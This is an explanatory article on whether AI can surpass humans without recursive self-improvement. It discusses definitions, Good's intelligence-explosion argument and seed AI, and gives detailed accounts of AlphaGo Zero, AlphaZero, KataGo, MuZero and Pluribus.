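# Superhuman AI without recursive self-improvement: the evidence from games and next-token prediction

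## What superhuman performance, recursive self-improvement and transformative AI mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves the methods for building AI, and each improved system is better at making further improvements. Since the 1960s, writers on the future of AI have often expected machines to far surpass human intelligence this way. Researchers have since built programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, and none of those programs first redesigned itself. This raises the question of whether AI can surpass humans at most intellectual work without recursive self-improvement, while people still design the systems and choose the training methods, and whether such systems could transform the world.

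In a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, a commenter called Shmi argued that recursive self-improvement is an unsolved and perhaps very hard research problem, and that superintelligence apparently requires it. Another commenter, Vaniver, asked how this fitted with the superhuman performance AI had already reached at Go. Shmi asked whether Vaniver really expected a human-designed model to become superhumanly intelligent without being able to change its own structure and algorithms, and called that a bold claim that even the people most alarmed about AI did not make. Vaniver answered that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, was better than humans at predicting the next token (a word, word fragment or symbol) in a text, although it did not seem to have all of human intelligence. If researchers found a training task close enough to intelligence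 itself, Vaniver would not be surprised if a human-designed system trained on it became superhumanly intelligent.

"Structure and algorithms" here means a neural network's architecture and its training algorithm. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, turns an input such as a board position or a passage of text into an output through many simple arithmetic steps. The weights are the numbers that determine how strongly each step affects the next, and a large model has billions of them. The architecture is the fixed plan that sets how many layers the network has and what connects to what. Training usually starts from random weights. A training algorithm, typically a form of gradient descent, compares the network's output with a target, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next example. Everyone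 in the exchange assumed that weights change in this way. Shmi's doubt was about the architecture and the training algorithm, which people had written and which did not change.

The exchange mixes three claims about what AI can do without recursive self-improvement, that is, without first redesigning itself. The most modest is that it can become superhuman at particular tasks. A far stronger claim is that it can become superhuman at nearly all cognitive tasks. The third is that it could be transformative, meaning that it could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Go is direct evidence for the first claim. It is only indirect evidence for the second, because most cognitive tasks lack fixed rules and a clear winner, and it has little bearing on how AI would affect an economy.

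None of the three claims requires that present designs be good enough. As a reply in the same thread pointed out, someone could have correctly said in 2012 that the architectures of the time could not beat the best Go players, but this would not have meant that beating them required recursive self-improvement. People designed something better. Also, even if a human-designed system could reach some level of ability, the first system to reach it may not be human-designed. That depends on how quickly AI takes over the work of designing AI, and on political choices about whether to let it.

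### Superhuman compared with whom

Superhuman performance, in the strict sense, means doing better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions. People often use the word more loosely, so whether a system counts as superhuman can depend on the definition. Suppose a program solves 70 of 100 hard mathematics problems in an hour, while an average adult solves 2, a working mathematician 50 and the best human contestant 80. The program is far better than most people and better than a typical expert, but it is not superhuman in the strict sense.

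Whether the program is superhuman also depends on the conditions. If it needs only five minutes and the session lasts ten, it still solves its 70 while the best contestant may manage 20, so it is superhuman under that time limit. If everyone has a month, the human may well be ahead again. Cost matters too. If the program's 70 solutions take $100,000 of computing and the contestant would have worked for $500, a win under the ten-minute limit has little practical value. A claim of superhuman performance is hard to assess if it omits the comparison group, the time or the cost, and much of the evidence comparing AI with experts depends on these details.

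A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, not just one. But Vaniver noted that people sometimes use the word for a system smarter than any one human and sometimes for a system smarter than all humans put together, which is a much higher bar.

AI can be transformative without being superhuman or recursively improving itself. A system about as capable as a skilled worker, but much cheaper, might have enormous effects through sheer numbers, a point Vaniver also made in the exchange. Conversely, a superintelligence would not be transformative if nobody used it.

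### Good's argument and the seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

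Good expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine, using a vast amount of artificial neural circuitry. Ultraintelligent machines would build only the later ones. Recursion explains what happens after the first machine exists, so Good's argument gives no reason to think that a machine must improve itself to surpass humans. If anything, the argument assumes that a machine can surpass humans without improving itself.

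Whether an explosion would then follow depends on how the gains change from one round to the next. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, recounts the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, a proof by induction that if each system can produce a slightly more capable successor, enough generations lead to superintelligence. The proof depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next system. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability grows more than tenfold in 25 generations. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before it, the total gain levels off at about 21%.

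Yampolskiy's example of diminishing gains is a program that makes other programs run faster. Running it on its own code may make it 20% faster, and running the faster version on itself may add only 3%. After a few more rounds, no further gain is possible. J. S. Hall raises a more basic objection. If humans can eventually build an artificial intellect equal to a human, that intellect could build another of the same level, but it does not follow that either could keep improving without limit.

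A different picture took hold around 2000, in which self-improvement comes first and produces superhuman ability. In a 1999 mailing-list thread, *Re: seed AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, claimed the term "seed AI" as his own and defined it as an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described his default scenario as a single seed AI, designed for self-improvement, that becomes superintelligent very quickly. For safety, he advised planning for the harder case, in which the system's design changes rapidly without needing human input and the process can start before the system has general intelligence. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a program that starts with minimal intelligence and reaches or passes the human level over many rounds of rewriting itself.

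Shmi's doubt makes good sense on this picture. If the initial program is weak and gains nearly all of its later ability by rewriting itself, then a system that cannot rewrite itself stays weak. An encyclopedia entry on LessWrong also held that self-improvement would be harder for architectures not designed for it, such as neural networks. That may still be true, but neural networks turned out to gain a great deal from training alone. Vaniver recalled that before deep learning, general AI had looked so distant that something like recursive self-improvement seemed necessary to reach it. In Vaniver's account, AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, made it plausible to get there without recursive self-improvement.

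The alternative to a seed AI is called a known-algorithm non-self-improving agent. An article of that name on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, describes a scenario in which people build the first decisively powerful AI out of algorithms they understand, and the AI does not modify itself extensively. Its advantage might come just from running on a very large cluster of computers. The article gives the example of something like deep learning on Google's or Amazon's machines that could solve protein folding and build nanotechnology, while its builders monitor it continuously and keep it from improving itself. This would make safety considerably simpler, because nobody would have to ensure that the system's goals survive a series of rewrites.

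Arbital leaves open whether such an agent could get there first. That depends on how much capability self-modification would add and at what stage, which nobody knew when the article appeared. Good intentions would also not be enough to keep a system in this category. The article's example is that people cannot rewrite their own brains, but they invented calculators, which let them do arithmetic in a way the brain does not by default. An AI that could not change its own code might build itself similar aids.

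### How AI systems get better

"Self-improvement" covers several different processes, which can be distinguished by the parts of a system that change. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, list five things that could change: the weights, the training data, the objective, the architecture and the overall code. Ordinary training changes only the weights. A model that learns from its own games or its own attempts at problems also produces training data. Some models also grade their own work, which supplies part of the objective. A system alters its own structure, code or learning algorithm only in what Weston and Foerster call algorithm or architecture self-modification. Recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs successively more capable versions of itself, is at the far end of their scale, and they describe it as "currently theoretical".

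Most of the scale, then, covers learning within a fixed method, in which the weights improve, sometimes on data that the system itself generates, while the architecture and the training algorithm stay as people designed them. The distinction is older than modern AI systems. *Re: Seed AI milestones* (Yudkowsky, 2002) quotes a 2002 message in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguished self-modification like that of the human brain, whose low-level learning algorithms are fixed.

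In AI-assisted research, AI does part of the work of building new AI, such as writing code or running experiments. Any part of the next system may change, including its architecture, but people decide what to try and what to keep. To separate these processes from recursive self-improvement, it also helps to ask who directs the change and whether the improved system becomes better at improving AI.

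| | What changes | Who directs the change | Does the result get better at improving AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning within a fixed method | The weights, sometimes the training data | People, through an algorithm they wrote | Not as part of the process |
| AI-assisted research | Potentially any part of the next system | People, with AI doing some of the work | Possibly, as the tools improve |
| Recursive self-improvement | Potentially any part of the next system | Increasingly or entirely AI | Yes, round after round |

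The last column matters most to Yampolskiy, who requires a recursively self-improving system to get "better at getting better". Adding hardware is not enough, because a system that buys more memory of a type it already has may perform better without getting better at improving itself. A system that invents a faster type of memory might qualify. A genetic algorithm, which tunes a program's settings by trial and selection, also falls short in his scheme, because the underlying method is unlikely to become fundamentally more capable.

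Expert iteration, a method behind some of the strongest game-playing programs, is a borderline case. It uses a network to search through possible moves, trains the network to copy the better choices that the search finds, and then searches again with the improved network. A participant in the 2023 thread judged that this was not really recursive self-improvement, but close. Each round builds on the results of the last, but the method cannot get past a limit imposed by the network's architecture because it cannot change the architecture.

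Agents that edit their own code are closer still to recursive self-improvement. An agent here is a language model together with the software that calls it and gives it tools. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), such an agent edited itself, and its score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks. But the code it edited was the software around a language model, and rewriting that is a much smaller matter than designing a better language model. According to *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026), a self-editing agent also usually works against a fixed test suite, and its progress slows or stalls once it has learned everything the tests can distinguish. The paper offers a method for getting past that limit and calls such agents "recursive self-improving", although people set up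 the loop.

### Narrow and broad definitions

The Cambridge usage is wider than Yampolskiy's, and some authors use the term much more broadly still. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. He includes an AI that builds an entirely new system as well as one that edits its own files, and he includes improvements that only speed up progress or soon fizzle out. His early examples of partly automated AI research include using AI to find better training algorithms in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022.

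The LessWrong entry defines recursive self-improvement narrowly, as improvements to a system's own ability to improve itself, and expects each step to yield exponentially more than the one before. It does not count human progress as recursive, because people have accumulated knowledge for fifty thousand years with the same brains. Yampolskiy is nearly as strict. He allows for an "indirect" form in which humans and AI design better AI together, but holds that this is not really self-improvement as long as the scientists themselves remain unenhanced.

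A standard equation that Ord discusses shows what the strict definitions build in. Let *A* be a measure of AI capability and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*,

where *k* is a positive constant and *r* measures how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. If *r* is 0, capability makes no difference to the rate, and growth is a straight line. If *r* is between 0 and 1, better systems do speed up progress, but growth stays slower than exponential. At exactly 1 it is exponential, and above 1 the curve heads for infinity at a finite date, which Ord takes as a sign that the model must fail before then. Any positive *r* gives a system that is better at improving because it is better. Yampolskiy, who expects the gains of a truly recursive system to become more substantial with time, is describing only part of that range. So two people can agree that AI speeds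 up AI research, agree even on the size of the effect, and still differ over whether to call it recursive self-improvement.

Such disagreements are about what words mean, but they affect the question of what AI can do without recursive self-improvement. On Ord's definition, the question has almost no content, because people already use AI to help build AI and it is hard to imagine a future system made without such help. Evidence could answer the question only under a narrower definition, where AI must improve the methods for building AI and become better at improving them as a result.

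A narrower definition still leaves room for disagreement. In the comments on the Arbital article, one reader saw no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design, arguing that tools for AI research will grow more powerful until human involvement stops being useful. A respondent conceded that a neural network undergoing gradient descent can be described as "improving itself", but held that with current systems this does not change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand what is going on. The substantive question is whether there is a point at which AI's contribution to its own design makes the result both much more capable and much harder to understand, or only a gradual increase in the share of the work that AI does.

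## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero surpassed human players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves to choose from, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. A strong program has to estimate which moves are worth examining and who is ahead long before the game ends.

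AlphaGo first learned from human games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*) trained a neural network on 30 million positions from KGS, a server where people play Go online. The network learned to predict the human player's move in 57% of positions it had not seen before. The researchers then had it play earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights to favour moves that led to wins. After this training, it beat the version trained only on human moves in more than 80% of games. A second network learned from self-play games to predict the winner, and a search program used both networks to look ahead. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

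AlphaGo had first trained on human games, so its victory did not show whether a program could surpass human players without them. DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, did so in 2017.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned only from games against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its single network, which has two outputs. The input is the current position, the seven positions before it and the colour to play. One output, *p*, gives a probability for each point on the board and for passing. The other, *v*, is a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that estimates the result for the player about to move. Before training, the random weights make both outputs useless for choosing moves or predicting the winner.

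The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly explores promising continuations and averages the network's judgements of the positions they lead to. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these explorations, called simulations, for every move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the tree of continuations examined so far. At every step it picks the move with the highest value of

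*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*,*a*) · √(Σ*N*(*s*,*b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*)).

Here *s* is a position and *a* is a move. *Q* is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, and *P* is the network's probability for it. *N* counts how often the search has tried the move, the sum counts the visits to all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions. The second favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, but it shrinks with each visit, so the search eventually tries neglected moves. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds it to the tree and includes its value in the average for every move along the path.

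Suppose there are only two moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and *c* is 1. For simplicity, suppose every simulation through A returns a value of 0.10 and every simulation through B returns 0.35, so the network has given the worse move the higher probability. Both scores start at zero, and the search breaks the tie in favour of A. After three visits to A, its score is 0.10 + 0.7 × √3/4, or about 0.40, while the score for the untried B is 0.3 × √3, or about 0.52. The fourth simulation therefore tries B and returns 0.35. Now A scores 0.10 + 0.7 × 2/4 = 0.45 and B scores 0.35 + 0.3 × 2/2 = 0.65, so the fifth simulation also tries B. After 100 simulations, the search has visited A 24 times and B 76 times.

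These visit counts become the lesson. The program turns them into a second list of probabilities, π, which in the example gives 0.24 to A and 0.76 to B. It uses π to choose its move, with some randomness early in the game for variety, and stores π together with the position. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program labels every stored position with *z*, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

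*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σπ(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + λ‖θ‖².

The first term measures the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The third, scaled by a small constant λ, discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from memorising its examples. If the network rated the position in the example at 0.2 and the player won, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second would be about 1.00, and would fall to about 0.55 if the network learned to give the two moves 24% and 76%.

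The cycle then repeated with a better network. At regular intervals, a new version played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. The best version generated the next 25,000 training games. Because its initial move predictions were better, the search spent fewer simulations on poor moves, and the resulting visit counts were better training targets than those of the previous round.

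A network can learn from a search that relies on the network's own evaluations because the new information ultimately comes from the rules of the game. The rules determine who won a finished game, so the network can first learn to evaluate positions close to the end. The search looks ahead to these positions, and its results correct the network's evaluations of earlier ones. Over many rounds of training, these corrections reach positions closer and closer to the opening.

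### The match results and Elo ratings

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and used 4.9 million games of self-play, with no human intervention. Training the network took 64 graphics processors (GPUs), and playing the games took additional hardware. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours, it played that version with the same two hours of thinking time per player as in the match against Lee, and won all 100 games. It used four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built for neural networks, while its opponent used 48.

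DeepMind then trained a network about twice as deep for 40 days, on 29 million games. This version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same architecture and learning algorithm but had started from human games and kept some handcrafted inputs. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

Silver and colleagues also rated the programs on the Elo scale, where the difference *d* between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score:

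*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 200-point lead in Elo rating means winning about 76% of games, and a 400-point lead about 91%. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master, 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol and 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui. Its 327-point lead over Master predicts a score of about 87 out of 100, close to the 89 it actually scored. Its 1,446-point lead over the Lee Sedol version predicts about one loss in 4,100 games, which is too rare to check in a match of ordinary length.

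When the network played its highest-probability move without search, its rating was 3,055. That is 2,130 points below the full program and slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. These results therefore show superhuman play only when the network was combined with search.

Elo ratings also have limits as evidence. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) points out that they assume transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. Rock-paper-scissors violates this assumption completely, and more complicated games may violate it in some cases. Ratings based only on games between versions of one program are also too high, so the AlphaGo Zero team included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human play.

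In the paper's tests, AlphaGo Zero played only other programs, so the claim that it was superhuman relies on indirect evidence. It won 100–0 and 89–11 against two programs that had beaten the best human players. These margins are strong evidence that it was superhuman in normal play, though a later attack on another Go program showed that an unusual opponent can still find weaknesses.

### Learning from human games instead

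To measure the effect of self-play, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves in human games from KGS. This network was stronger at first, but the self-play program overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, its top-ranked move matched the professional's in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the network from the three-day self-play run. The self-play network was better at predicting who would win those games.

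So a network can predict expert moves better than another network without being the stronger player, and agreement with human experts becomes a poor measure of strength once a program can beat them. The comparison does not show that human games are harmful, because the imitating network was not improved through self-play, as Master was, and Master also surpassed the best professionals. It also doesn't settle whether imitation alone can make a model stronger than the people it imitates, which other researchers have studied with chess models trained on human games.

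AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go, though not in the order people learn it. During training it found common joseki, the standard sequences of moves in a corner, and later came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. Ladders, which are repeating capture sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only late in training.

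### AlphaZero

The method might still have suited Go unusually well. Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board, and the network was a type designed for images, where the same pattern can appear anywhere. In chess, different pieces move differently, some rules depend on the square, and many games end in a draw. Chess programs had also been superhuman for years without learning in this way. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and its successors combined a very fast search with position-scoring formulas that programmers and strong players had refined by hand.

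*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) applied a simplified version of the AlphaGo Zero method to all three games. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, using the same architecture and algorithm and changing only the amount of random exploration and the schedule for how fast the weights change. In matches between programs, each had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

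| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 9 hours | Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | About 12 hours | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | About 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Won 61% of games |

The short training times are misleading unless one also considers the hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its games, so nine hours of chess training took about 45,000 chip-hours, or roughly five years on a single chip. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player, but it needed far more practice. An earlier version of the work, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reports 44 million training games for chess, which would take a person playing ten games a day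 about 12,000 years.

During a game, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, against 60 million for Stockfish. It still beat Stockfish with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, and the 2017 paper suggests that this helps because the network's errors tend to cancel out. Conventional chess programs instead assume that both sides will choose their best moves, so a single badly misjudged position can determine the evaluation of a whole line of play.

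It is hard to say exactly how much better AlphaZero was than Stockfish, because the two ran on different hardware. Stockfish used 44 processor cores, while AlphaZero used 44 cores and four TPUs. The first published match, which AlphaZero won with 28 wins and 72 draws, also gave both sides a fixed minute per move. The 2018 paper improved on this by using championship time limits and playing 1,000 games. AlphaZero also clearly won further matches, including those against a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong library of opening moves. Its superiority over the chess programs of the time therefore did not depend on one set of conditions.

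### KataGo and the value of better methods

Other groups soon repeated the Go result. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or some 74 GPU-years. KataGo, an open-source program, then surpassed ELF with about 1.4 GPU-years of training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the training run, which took 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and used 4.2 million self-play games, and roughly estimates that it was about 50 times more computationally efficient than ELF's. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF when each program searched the same number of positions.

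Wu tested which improvements mattered by leaving out one at a time in shorter training runs of about two days and estimating how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Wu's improvement | What it does | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying search length | Searches deeply on some moves and quickly on the rest, so that more games finish | 1.37× |
| Forced exploration | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then removes the wasted visits from the training target | 1.25× |
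| Global pooling | Gives each part of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60× |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | 1.30× |
| Predicting territory and score | Trains the network to predict who will own each point and by how much the winner will win | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Supplies facts such as which stones a ladder can capture | 1.55× |

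Multiplied together, these factors give a speed-up of about nine times. Wu thinks this is probably an underestimate, because several of the improvements were still becoming more useful when the short runs stopped. Predicting territory shows how more detailed feedback can reduce the training needed. If a program loses a long game because it misjudged one corner, a record of who ended up owning each point shows where the mistake was, which the final result alone does not.

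Once training had begun, KataGo, like AlphaGo Zero, improved by learning within a fixed method. But the difference between 74 GPU-years and 1.4 came largely from changes that Wu himself made to the method.

Today's strongest programs play better than AlphaZero's opponents or the original KataGo did. In 2022 KataGo was still the strongest publicly available Go program, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). By then its networks had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as in the original run.

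### Trading training for search

AlphaGo Zero was much stronger with search than without it, which suggests that computation done before a game can partly replace computation done during it. Jones measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex suits this because its rules are simple and the board can be any size. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and played them against one another and against a program that plays perfectly on those boards.

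On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training computation made up for about 15 times less search. For example, with ten times the training, a program that examined 300 positions per move could play about as well by examining 20. This trade-off holds until the search examines only one position. Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less computation than gaining it through training. He attributes the difference to the fact that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play across all of them.

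The choice between more training and more search depends on how often people will use the program. Training happens once, but search runs on every move, so heavy training makes sense for a program that will play millions of games. For a single important match, it may be better to train less and search more.

More computation brought steady gains over a wide range. In the middle of that range, a tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games. The curves were smooth, without sudden jumps that might have meant a network had discovered some key idea. Jones had wondered whether he would see such jumps, and he cautions that their absence may be peculiar to Hex.

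### Is self-play recursive self-improvement?

DeepMind's description makes self-play sound a lot like recursive self-improvement. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) write that the system "becomes its own teacher", with each round producing a slightly stronger player and better games to learn from. Separating what people supplied from what the system learned helps to assess that description.

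The phrase "without human knowledge" is accurate for Go strategy, but not for the design of the learning system. People supplied the exact rules of Go, so that the program could list the legal moves, work out the position after any sequence of moves and score a finished game. They also chose a network shaped to fit the board, wrote the search and the loss function, and provided the hardware. For AlphaGo Zero, they built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, which gave the program eight versions of every example. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry. Everything else about how to play, from the value of a corner to the best reply in a particular fight, came from the learned weights.

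Silver and colleagues tested how much the network's design mattered by training several architectures on the same set of self-play games and comparing the resulting players. Replacing the older type of network, used in the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, with a newer type that had done well at recognising images added over 600 Elo points. Using one network for both moves and evaluations, instead of two, added around another 600. People made both changes, which self-play could not have made.

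The method is more generally called expert iteration. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which applied it to Hex, calls the search the expert and the network its apprentice. The paper compares the apprentice's progress to the way repeated study improves a person's intuitions.

Expert iteration changes only the weights and the training data, through an algorithm that people wrote. It is less clear whether the result gets better at improving AI. A stronger apprentice makes a stronger expert, which produces better training data for the next apprentice. In that narrow sense, AlphaGo Zero gets better at improving a Go player, so the LessWrong participant who called expert iteration close to recursive self-improvement had a reasonable case.

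AlphaGo Zero learns the same way throughout training. A late version runs the same number of simulations as an early one, reduces the same loss and has the same layers. It has no way to find out that predicting territory would speed up its training, as Wu did, or to replace its own architecture. Training improves its knowledge of Go, but that knowledge never gives it a better way to learn. Self-play therefore doesn't count as recursive self-improvement under the definition that requires AI to improve the methods for building AI.

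DeepMind came closer to recursive self-improvement when it prepared AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. It used an automatic optimiser to retune the constants in the search and tested the settings with the network from the three-day run, so an earlier system helped to adjust the method for a later one. But people set up the optimiser, and it could only choose values for a few numbers in a search they had already designed. AlphaZero later reused the same settings for all three games without further tuning for each game.

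### Why the gains level off

In practice, a program that trains on its own search results improves by less and less, for several reasons that the two-move example helps to explain. If the network learns to give A and B probabilities of 0.24 and 0.76, the next search, with everything else unchanged, visits A about 7 times in 100 and B about 93 times. Training on that result moves the network further towards B, but by a smaller amount, because A has little probability left to lose. Once the search agrees with the network, more training on that position changes the move probabilities almost not at all. If both favour a bad move because 1,600 simulations are too few to find the refutation, the mistake may survive many rounds of training.

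Network size also limits playing strength. In each of Jones's training runs, strength followed an S-shaped curve, starting at the level of random play, rising and then flattening out. Larger networks could reach a higher plateau. Wu got around this limit in KataGo by replacing its small network with progressively larger ones during the main run.

In some games, perfect play also sets a ceiling that no method can pass. Jones's best programs matched perfect play on every board he tested. The compute needed to do so grew about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, so a method that plays perfectly on a small board can still be far from perfect on a large one.

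Even well below the ceiling on playing strength, each further gain requires more computation. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that the Elo rating of AlphaZero-style programs rises with the logarithm of computation. On Jones's figures for Hex, each 500-point gain requires ten times as much total computation. This is very different from an intelligence explosion. However, Elo does not measure general capability, so these curves cannot show how better AI would affect AI research.

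More computation can make a program worse. Neumann and Gros found that in checkers and Oware, a board game in which players move and capture seeds, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. In both games, many lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so late positions appear unusually often in the training data. The larger networks got better at evaluating those late positions and worse at evaluating early ones, which matter more for winning. Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the larger networks had not reached the limit of perfect play.

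## Other games, and where game-playing systems still fail

Go, chess and shogi suit self-play unusually well because the program has the exact rules, and only two players take turns on a board both can see in full. Later systems have done without one or more of these conditions, and some became superhuman while others were only strong.

### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search depended on the exact rules of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches using a learned model instead.

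MuZero's model begins with a representation function, which turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A dynamics function uses a hidden state and a possible move to predict the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A prediction function then estimates good moves and the eventual result, much as AlphaZero's network does. To look five moves ahead, MuZero applies the dynamics function five times. Training adjusts all three functions together to make their predictions match the search results, rewards and outcomes from real play. A hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as it supports those predictions.

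MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It played no matches against people, so calling it superhuman at these games relies on AlphaZero's record. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where 100% is the level of human testers. The testers were not the world's best players, so this is superhuman only in the looser sense. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per Atari game, about ten and a half years of continuous play at normal speed.

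MuZero still relied on the real game to determine which moves were legal in the current position and who had won at the end. It shows that a planner can learn its own simulator, but it needed a real game to learn from. The learned model was also better for some games than others. In Go, MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero even with 100 times as much thinking time per move as in training. In Atari, searching beyond about 100 simulations brought no further gain, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

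### Hidden cards and hidden pieces

MuZero was not built for games like poker, in which players cannot see each other's cards. Suppose a player bets $100 into a $100 pot in the last round of betting. If she bets only with strong hands, a sensible opponent always folds, and her strong hands earn nothing extra. If half her bets are bluffs, the opponent should always call, because calling wins $200 half the time and loses $100 the other half. If one in three of her bets is a bluff, the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. The value of a bluff therefore depends on how she would have played other hands, and a search that gives each position a single fixed value cannot take this into account.

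Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* presented Pluribus, a 2019 program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. According to the journal's summary, Pluribus learned by playing against five copies of itself. During a game, it looked several moves ahead and considered different strategies the other players might adopt.

Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. It won about $480 per 100 hands, according to Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*. Brown said this was roughly the margin by which elite professionals aim to beat weaker players. Carnegie Mellon University reported another test, in which Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program and lost. Elias holds the record for World Poker Tour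 titles, and Ferguson has won six World Series of Poker events. These results are good evidence of superhuman play, though the 13 professionals were not necessarily the best in the world.

Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible two-card hands in Texas hold'em. The methods that worked for poker need more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows, so they were of little use for Stratego. DeepMind's DeepNash played worse than the best humans, though it reached the top three on Gravon, an online platform, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

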